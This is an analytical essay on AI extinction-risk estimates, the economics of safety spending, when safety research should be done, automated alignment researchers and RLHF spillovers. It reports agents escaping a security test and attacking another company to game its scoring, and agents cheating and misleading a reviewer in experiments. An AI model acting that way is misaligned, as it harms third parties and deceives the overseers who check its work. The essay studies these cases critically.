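A different kind of survey suggests less concern about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from thousands of hand-sorted free-text answers that extinction was not what worried AI researchers. Portfolio, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. But a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main concern, particularly if they see misinformation every day. In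 the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research, even though respondents were evenly split between wanting AI to develop faster and slower than it does now (34% each).

Other alarming figures depend on a low threshold for "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At $10 million a life, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. Extinction is far worse than either, so none of these estimates should be used in a calculation about extinction.

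### Probabilities without a reference class, a theory or a record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to putting a probability on the risk at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a way to justify such estimates and find none.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. AI risk has no such class, because we know of no other civilizations that built advanced AI. People offer substitutes, such as species that met a more intelligent competitor, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any is similar enough. A risk can sometimes be estimated from a theory instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and the number of asteroids of each size, even though no large one has hit a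 city. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems behave as they become more capable.

That leaves the judgment of experienced forecasters, but we can learn very little from their records about how well they predict rare events. Suppose a gloomy forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and a calm one gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, the calm forecaster looks better, but there would be a 37% chance of that outcome even if the gloomy one were exactly right. We would need hundreds of cases to tell the two apart, and we can't get even one for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also think there is reason to expect the estimates to be too high, because people who already believe in the danger are more likely to become AI risk experts.

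Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* adds reasons why the risk should be low. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and organizations have to change how they work before they can use it, which they do most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A system would therefore have to work reliably in many minor jobs before anyone gave it control over something important, and failures in those jobs would warn people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They think people can limit what a very capable system is able to do by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and using existing security methods, without first making sure that it has the right goals.

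This account is a serious alternative to the story in which one system suddenly outwits everybody. But a laboratory can run a powerful system internally, and give it tools, long before any customer adopts it, and slow adoption offers no protection at that stage. The argument that monitoring and restricted permissions will hold also needs evidence about how well companies apply them. The account doesn't produce a probability either. Someone could think it 90% likely to be right and still have to judge what would happen if it is wrong.

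### Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes the next step, in which people turn a probability into an enormous value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* he considers a simple world where every century is worth v and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk lowers it from 20% to 18%. That adds 2 percentage points to the chance of having this century and the four expected after it, which is worth 2% × 5v, or 0.1v. In general, removing a share f of this century's risk is worth f × v, whatever the size of r. Removing all of it is worth only one century, because the same risk returns in the next one.

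A high risk therefore isn't enough to make reducing it astronomically valuable. The danger must also be temporary. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, the same two-percentage-point reduction would be worth about 200 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Some advocates believe the danger is temporary, often because they expect advanced AI to make humanity safe, but they need to argue for it.

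In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that some well-known calculations assume a program reduces risk over the whole future, when it can affect only the next few decades. They also leave out other threats that could kill the people the program saved, and assume that future populations will be as large as the available resources allow.

These criticisms all apply to arguments that count future generations. They barely affect Jones's baseline or Shulman and Thornley's calculation, neither of which depends on future generations. They also have little effect on Jones's variation with one future generation, since even a 20% risk per century would leave most of that generation's value intact.

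Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is more relevant to a budget based on living people, because it concerns the risk itself. Many catastrophe scenarios require AI systems to improve themselves faster and faster until nobody can keep up. Thorstad argues that improvements usually get harder to find. For example, to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects slow steps, such as building hardware, to hold back progress. If he's right, sudden takeover is less likely. The laboratories have started to argue the opposite. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had increased his confidence that progress could extend into self-improvement. He has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check those results.

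### How well did the forecasters predict AI?

A common reply to the low estimates is that the superforecasters have been badly wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by 2025. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

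This reflects poorly on the superforecasters, but it doesn't measure how well they predict harm. Across all 38 questions, they and the experts were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. More importantly, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about existential risk. The results so far therefore don't favor either the high or the low risk estimates.

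A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the superforecasters' risk estimates would rise if they corrected their views on progress. The institute asked 78 of them to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

A newer survey points to an effect of about the same size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Even the rapid figure is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave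 in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups were different people, so this isn't a trend, but it suggests that who counts as an expert affects the estimates as much as how fast AI advances.

The panel's experts gave a 62% chance, and its superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters seem to doubt mainly that serious harm would lead to extinction.

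### What the 2026 incidents change

The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article summarizing the outside investigation.

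This is evidence for several steps in the argument for catastrophe: AI systems can pursue a goal in ways their developer didn't authorize, they can work together on it, and a leading company's containment can fail. It also weakens the claim that slow adoption will give people time, because it happened without any customer adopting anything.

The later steps remain as speculative as before. Pursuing a better test score is different from seeking lasting control over people, and breaking into a company's computers is far easier than killing everyone while they resist. Incidents can also lower the eventual risk. Some members of the 2026 panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

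As an example of an informative question, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some alarming result has a 20% chance of happening. If it does happen, their estimate rises to about 3.4%, and otherwise it falls to about 0.4%. If the July attack counted as a result of that kind, a sceptic might reasonably triple their estimate. Tripling 0.12% gives 0.36%, which is still far below Hubinger's 10%.

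### What the low estimates imply for spending

To compare these estimates with a budget, we have to convert risk by 2100 into risk per decade. The simplest way is to assume that the risk is the same in every decade after the forecast. The superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years then becomes about 0.05% per decade, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 0.4%.

If we value 340 million American lives at $10 million each, as before, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years (about $3.1 trillion) pays for itself only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points. If today's total effort costs $3 billion a year, a decade of it has to lower the risk by about 0.0009 points to break even. The table shows the required reduction as a share of each estimated risk.

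| Estimate of the risk | Per decade | Share that 1% of GDP a year must remove | Share that $3 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor: 0.0005% by 2120 | 0.00005% | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| Sceptics in the 2023 study: 0.12% by 2100 | 0.016% | More than all of it | 6% |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | More than all of it | 2% |
| Tournament's AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 23% | 0.2% |
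| Concerned group in the 2023 study: 20% by 2100 | 2.9% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

If the superforecasters' estimate is right, spending 1% of GDP wouldn't be worth it even if it eliminated the risk. This is the sceptics' strongest result because it doesn't depend on Jones's curve or on assumptions about how well safety research works. At the experts' 3%, or 0.4% per decade, whether the spending is worth it depends on how effective it is. That figure is just above the break-even risk of about 0.3% in Jones's published model. Correcting his units raises the break-even risk to about 3%, which is far above the experts' figure and roughly equal to the concerned group's 2.9%.

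These results depend heavily on the assumption that risk is equal in every decade. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38% fell within the decade when very advanced AI arrives, spending 1% of GDP in that decade would need to remove about a quarter of the risk to be worthwhile, which is at least possible. But their forecasts put most of the risk after 2050 and imply only about 0.015% per decade between 2030 and 2050, which makes large spending now look even worse. Timing matters even more for the AI Impacts median. Spread evenly to 2100, 10% is about 1.4% per decade, and optimal spending under Jones's corrected baseline would again be zero. It would return to his enormous levels only if most of the 10% fell within one decade.

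AI could also kill many people without causing extinction. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If each catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, including them would raise expected deaths by almost half, which still wouldn't justify spending 1% of GDP on safety. If they killed a third on average, that spending would be justified only if it prevented about three-quarters of the expected deaths.

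It is much harder to argue that today's spending is too high. On the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, $3 billion a year would have to remove about 2% of the risk over a decade to be worth the money. Nobody has shown that it does, but it isn't absurd to hope so. The calculation also understates the benefit because it leaves out smaller disasters and everyone outside the United States, but the last billion may achieve much less than the average. Someone who accepts the 0.38% estimate can therefore think current spending is too low or too high, depending on what they think the money achieves.

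James Fodor's estimate, which Hadshar lists for comparison, is the only one in the table low enough that today's level of effort would be too high however effective it is. He puts the risk at 0.0005% over a century, and if that is right, even $200 million a year would cost more than removing the entire risk is worth. But anyone who uses this figure has to be confident that the superforecasters, whom many people consider too relaxed about AI, have overestimated the risk about a thousandfold.

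### Why an unreliable probability isn't a low one

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that nobody can justify a risk estimate of 10%, because there is no reference class, theory or track record to base it on. An estimate of 0.1% has the same problem. Their argument that experts are a self-selected group is a reason to lower the estimate, but it gives no way to work out by how much.

Uncertainty about the probability can raise the amount worth spending. Expected harm depends on the average of the probabilities someone considers possible, weighted by how plausible each one is. If someone is 90% confident in the superforecasters' 0.05% per decade but thinks there's a 10% chance that the concerned group's 2.9% is right, their average is 0.33%, nearly seven times the superforecasters' figure. Spending 1% of GDP would then be justified if it removed about 28% of the risk, whereas at 0.05% even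 removing all of the risk would not justify it.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can propose a frightening scenario, ask for a 10% weight on it and let it dominate the calculation. The weight needs a defense just as the original probability did. With a weight of 1%, the average would be only 0.08%, too low to justify spending 1% of GDP. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they see no good reason to choose 10% over 1%. But to conclude that today's few billion dollars are too much, they would need positive evidence that the risk is near Fodor's estimate or evidence that the money does very little, not just evidence that other people's estimates are unreliable.

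## Is safety work worth less when it is done early?

One argument that safety spending achieves little is that it may come too early. Critics give three reasons. Nobody knows yet what the dangerous systems will look like, so researchers may be studying the wrong problem. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. And AI may soon do safety research so much faster than people that a human researcher's work in 2026 will hardly matter.

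These objections all apply to research, not to safeguards for systems already in use. They also concern when society should spend, and only indirectly how much. If research will be twice as productive in a few years, society should move some of its budget to those years, and it might want a bigger total budget because each dollar would buy more.

### Mars and the turbojet

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the argument in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence he pointed to machine translation systems,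 which had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read but still translated much worse than people do. He repeated the Mars comparison at a conference a year later. Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying he didn't object to committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to join one.

*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports a different comparison, made in June 2023 by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said that asking how to make them safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with Time, he added that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Time's editors attached a note about the harm caused by that trial and error.

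Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one killed at most a few hundred people. Some work done before the jet age also helped. Two Comet jetliners broke up in 1954 because of metal fatigue, which engineers had been studying in railway axles since the nineteenth century. Nobody could have designed a safe jet airliner in 1930, but research on metal fatigue would have been worth funding that year. Early AI safety research could be like trying to design the airliner in 1930 or like studying metal fatigue.

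LeCun also said that if people realize a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it". To realize that, they need tests that detect the danger, and somebody has to develop those tests first.

Both men were more favorable to safety work when the alternative was a pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation about the open letter of March 2023, Ng said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than stopping, and LeCun agreed. Ng thought models like ChatGPT were much less toxic than their predecessors. The two may not have changed their minds, since someone who thinks safety work is unproductive while the technology is remote should want more of it as the technology gets closer.

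### Ord's reasons for and against waiting

Toby Ord considered when to do safety work in a 2014 analysis. His main reason for waiting, which he called nearsightedness, is that someone who starts later knows more and is less likely to waste the effort. Someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe might then learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that they had studied the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway.

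Ord gave four considerations in favor of doing work early. Course setting, or working out what the field should be doing, helps more before people have gone a long way in the wrong direction. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or fixing a badly run organization, brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Growth means using today's work to get more work later, and Ord thought an hour of recruiting could plausibly produce a hundred hours of future work. The last consideration, serial depth, applies to projects whose stages must be done in order, like the floors of a building. Ord was least sure how much that one mattered.

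Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. On those figures, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research done that year, but only about ten hours of the same research done later. He made an exception for early research that would itself attract people, for instance by making the subject academically credible enough for mainstream scientists to join.

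Ord was writing in 2014, when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. Nearly half of those 26 years have passed, so nearsightedness should be a weaker objection now, even for someone whose forecast hasn't changed. Growth also has less time to produce results. A student recruited in 2014 could be leading a research group today, while one recruited in 2026 might still be in graduate school when the important decisions come. Ord's reasoning therefore supports a larger share of direct research now than it did when he wrote.

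### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a grant will buy twice as much research next year because the tools will be better, but there's a 20% chance that the system it's meant to make safe arrives first, leaving the research useless. Waiting multiplies the expected value of the grant by

2 × 0.8 = 1.6

so the funder should wait. With a 20% chance of missing the deadline, waiting pays as long as productivity rises by more than 25% in the year.

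If the same numbers hold next year, the funder should wait again. Three years of waiting multiplies the expected value by about 4.1, but there's a 49% chance that the deadline passes first and the money achieves nothing. If every funder reasons this way, there will be no research in the cases where AI arrives early, which is where the first few projects would have been worth most. The factor of 1.6 applies to one funder whose choice doesn't affect how much work others do.

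It also assumes that the work can be done quickly once it starts. A project that needs three consecutive years is worth nothing if it begins two years before the deadline, however good the tools are in other respects. With a 20% chance each year that the deadline arrives, the probabilities of finishing in time are:

| When the project starts | How long it takes | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
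| Now | 3 years | 51% |
| In one year, with no help from AI | 3 years | 41% |
| In one year, with AI halving every stage | 1.5 years | 57% |
| In one year, with AI halving only half of the work | 2.25 years | 48% |

Waiting is better than starting now only if AI shortens nearly the whole project. That's realistic for writing and running code, but much less so for passing a law, negotiating a treaty or finding out how a system behaves over many months of use.

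Finally, the example is about money, which funders can save for later, but researchers can't save their time. For a researcher who thinks safety work is premature, the relevant comparison is between doing it in 2026 and what they would do that year instead, whether that's studying, recruiting or building better chatbots.

### The case for aiming at early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the point about early arrival into a model. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared research aimed at AI that comes "soon" (within 20 years) with research aimed at AI that comes "later" (20 to 70 years away). The ratio of their values is

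v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where S is soon and L is later. Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total amount of work that everyone will have done by the time it's needed.

The last factor is inverted because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one additional researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the number of researchers. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on making it safe, so one more person today makes less difference.

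He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that ten times as much work would go into the late one. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so by these estimates research for the early scenario was worth about three times as much as research for the late one.

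Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work in proportion. Adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem then keeps the total 1% higher from that point on, so the date of arrival no longer matters. The result depends instead on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The median ratio between those amounts was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is about 0.66, so research for the late scenario is about 50% more valuable. He expected the truth to be between the two results.

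The numbers don't deserve much weight, because three of the four inputs come from five people each, all at one institute, and combining their most extreme answers puts the first ratio anywhere from 0.12 to about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself hesitated to take the output at face value. But the models show why being unlikely to come soon is a poor reason to neglect the possibility of early arrival. He also noticed that people have a motive to neglect it, since if the chance of early arrival is 1%, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish.

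Cotton-Barratt counts dates up to 2035 as "soon", but more recent work distinguishes between dates within that period. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the AI strategy institute Forethought, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 with full automation in 2035 or 2045. An early date means fewer people work on the problem, as Cotton-Barratt said. But it also gives money and knowledge less time to grow, and Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. Forethought concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably aim at the early date, while donors may do more good aiming at a somewhat later one, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. Neither group should wait for the 2040s if its aim is to prevent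 a takeover.

### Working on the finished system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks much of the best safety research will become possible only when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) is ready to deploy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he expects moderate progress until then, while researchers can study AGI's predecessors and work on theory but don't know the final design. Once the system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures and use its abilities to speed up the research. Bostrom calls the resulting jump in progress a "safety windfall". He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by a return to the earlier rate and eventually very slow progress because the easy problems have been solved.

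This pattern is an assumption in a model of when to release AI, not a measurement. It's plausible, since most engineers would rather test the actual machine than guess. But the size of the windfall depends on how long developers wait before release. Suppose research on the finished system is ten times as productive and the developer waits three months. Each researcher then does the equivalent of two and a half ordinary years of work. If the system is still five years away, the same person could do twice as much by working on safety until then. If the wait is only six weeks, about as long as Anthropic has postponed training its next model, the windfall is little more than one ordinary year of work. It would exceed the five years of earlier work only if the developer waited longer than six months.

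To use those months, researchers would also need trained staff, secure computers and some idea of which tests to run, and a company can't put all of that together in six weeks. So even if Bostrom is right about productivity, some early work is valuable because it makes the late work possible.

### Which early ideas lasted?

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety ideas from before 2020 are still in use, but it is fairly clear what happened to several well-known ones.

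Training on human preferences has been the biggest success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, asked which was better, and trained the agent to do what people preferred. Companies later used this method to turn language models into assistants, including the ones Ng praised in 2023. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat model. This is strong evidence against the claim that work on weak systems can't transfer, because a method developed on Atari games and simulated robots also worked on language models. It's weaker evidence that safety funding was needed, because the method made products better and companies would probably have found it anyway, though perhaps later.

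*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper, included reward hacking among its five problems, meaning that a system exploits flaws in how people score it instead of doing what they want. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to get around a test's scoring. The paper identified the right problem ten years early, but knowing about it for that long hasn't been enough to solve it.

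Other ideas have fared worse. Around 2018, researchers devised penalties for unwanted side effects and tested them in tiny grid worlds, but the penalties have no obvious role in how companies train language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication instead.

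The early ideas that lasted were mostly about learning systems in general, while those that faded tended to assume a particular kind of AI. The sample is small, though, and biased in favor of early work, since people remember the ideas that succeeded.

### Can AI do the research instead?

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people might only need to build one AI system that was safe enough and good enough at alignment research to solve the rest of the problem. By 2026 researchers could test part of this idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents that researched how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic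 says the agents outperformed human researchers.

The most detailed test so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce one failure at a time in a small open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
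| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it has internally judged false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
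| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Other agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Each researcher agent then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted the score for the whole team. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score was how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve all of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge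 or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence of transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, though it covers only a small part of the gap to a frontier model.

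Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

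The comparison favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the humans each had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat it as a direct comparison and that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. Still, at $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips they trained on, while eight hours of a human researcher at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

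A further experiment was closer to what a company would need. The slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

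### Why the automated researchers still needed early work

The agents relied heavily on existing papers. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on a method from 2023, and their work on jailbreaks used a technique from 2024. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in one sycophancy run, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though the size of the effect is uncertain because this was a single run. Giving the agents a human researcher's new idea to start from made no difference.

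The agents also needed a score to improve. When they optimized for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, so people had to find or build several good benchmarks for each failure. The study's first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the claim sound more general than it is. The later title, which includes "well-characterized", is more accurate. Nobody has a good benchmark for a failure that hasn't appeared yet, or for whether a system far more capable than its overseers is hiding something. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may show up only after days of independent work. Agents can't test hundreds of ideas on such failures in a weekend, so automated safety research could fall behind automated capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

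In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that on problems with no reliable score, people would have to judge the agents' work themselves and could approve research with mistakes they missed. Even on problems with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was harmless, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

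The more likely AI help is to arrive in time, the more the prospect of automation should reduce today's research. Suppose AI will eventually do a hundred times as much work on a problem as people have done so far. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, a human's work today then loses about 99% of its value. If there's only a 50% chance that this help comes before the deadline, the loss is about half, and at 90% it's 89%. AI already helps with sycophancy, but the chance that it will help in time with detecting deliberate deception by a system smarter than its overseers might be below 50%.

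Theory is the hardest case. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete theory is useful, because people can ask a future AI to continue it instead of relying more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to the post, thinks that short timelines still make such research about a tenth as useful, and that a flawed theory could mislead the AI. He also suspects that theorists like the argument because it justifies work they already wanted to do. The agents' dependence on earlier papers partly supports Nesov's argument, but those papers described methods that already worked.

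### What should wait, and what shouldn't

"Immature systems" was a fair description of AI in 2015, when Ng could point to bad translations. It doesn't fit systems that carry out research for two days or break into another company's computers. An AI that could kill everyone doesn't exist yet and might have a different design from today's systems, so LeCun's comparison still applies to attempts to guarantee its safety in advance. But many of the failures that worry researchers already occur in products people use, and researchers can study them there.

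Some work should still wait. A new training method to fix a failure that already has good benchmarks will be easier to find next year, and AI agents may find it without help. Detailed studies of one model's quirks should also wait if its successor is months away, unless they are meant to protect that model's current users.

Other work loses value with every month of delay. Before people can hand much of the work over to AI, they need to build benchmarks for failures that have none and work out how to check research they can't easily judge. Training researchers, securing computers and writing laws also take time that better software won't remove.

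This affects the size of the budget as well as its timing. A large share of recent safety papers are about alignment training and resistance to hostile inputs, the areas where the agents did well. If any part of safety research has already passed the optimum, it's probably human work in areas like these, where a team of agents can now try 150 methods for about the price of one person's idea.

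## Does safety research speed up AI capabilities?

Some critics think that part of safety research is worse than useless because it has capability spillovers, meaning that it makes AI systems more capable and so brings dangerous ones closer. This objection comes mostly from people who are very worried about AI, and it depends on their being right to worry. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny and the benefits of AI are huge should count spillovers as a bonus and a reason to fund more safety research. The objection is therefore hard to combine with the claim that risk estimates are inflated. It also applies only to research, not to safeguards or delay.

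### How safety research could help capabilities

A safety method can make models more useful. Companies struggle to sell a model that ignores instructions or invents facts, so fixing those faults brings in revenue, which pays for larger models.

Findings about how models work can also suggest better designs. In 2022 interpretability researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, another group working on an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models, used a test based on induction heads to find out why their models lagged behind. They then designed a new component, H3, to fix the weakness. Little evidence suggests that such cases are common, and researchers have had trouble making interpretability useful even for safety. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability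 team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method. The team made them a lower priority.

Finally, people who worry about AI can attract money and talent to it. Some of them helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which later trained several of the world's strongest models. This may have sped up AI more than any safety paper did, but cutting research grants wouldn't undo it.

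### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and DeepMind first tried on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, had written about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge what a system does and train it toward the actions they rate highly. Most researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive for this to work. He wanted to show that it was practical so that people would move on to its deeper problems, such as how to judge actions that nobody fully understands.

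A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to expand. In 2018, OpenAI formed a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019.

To make a chatbot this way, developers usually begin by having people write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

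1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the chatbot so that it maximizes

r(answer) − β × (drift from the original model)

The penalty for drift, whose weight is β, discourages the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to fool the reward model.

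In early 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, although it didn't know more. ChatGPT, released that November, combined the same method with a stronger underlying model.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano defended the work two months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits yet, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it as it became more important. He expected spillovers from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI. He also thought that holding RLHF back would make people underestimate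 AI for longer and face a more abrupt change later. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, replied in February with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It pointed out that few people worked at the frontier of machine learning before ChatGPT, so an idea that looked obvious to Christiano might not have occurred to others for some time. If every safety researcher excused small accelerations because someone else would soon cause them, the accelerations would add up. Conjecture also rejected the argument about abrupt change, because finding everything current models can do itself advances capabilities.

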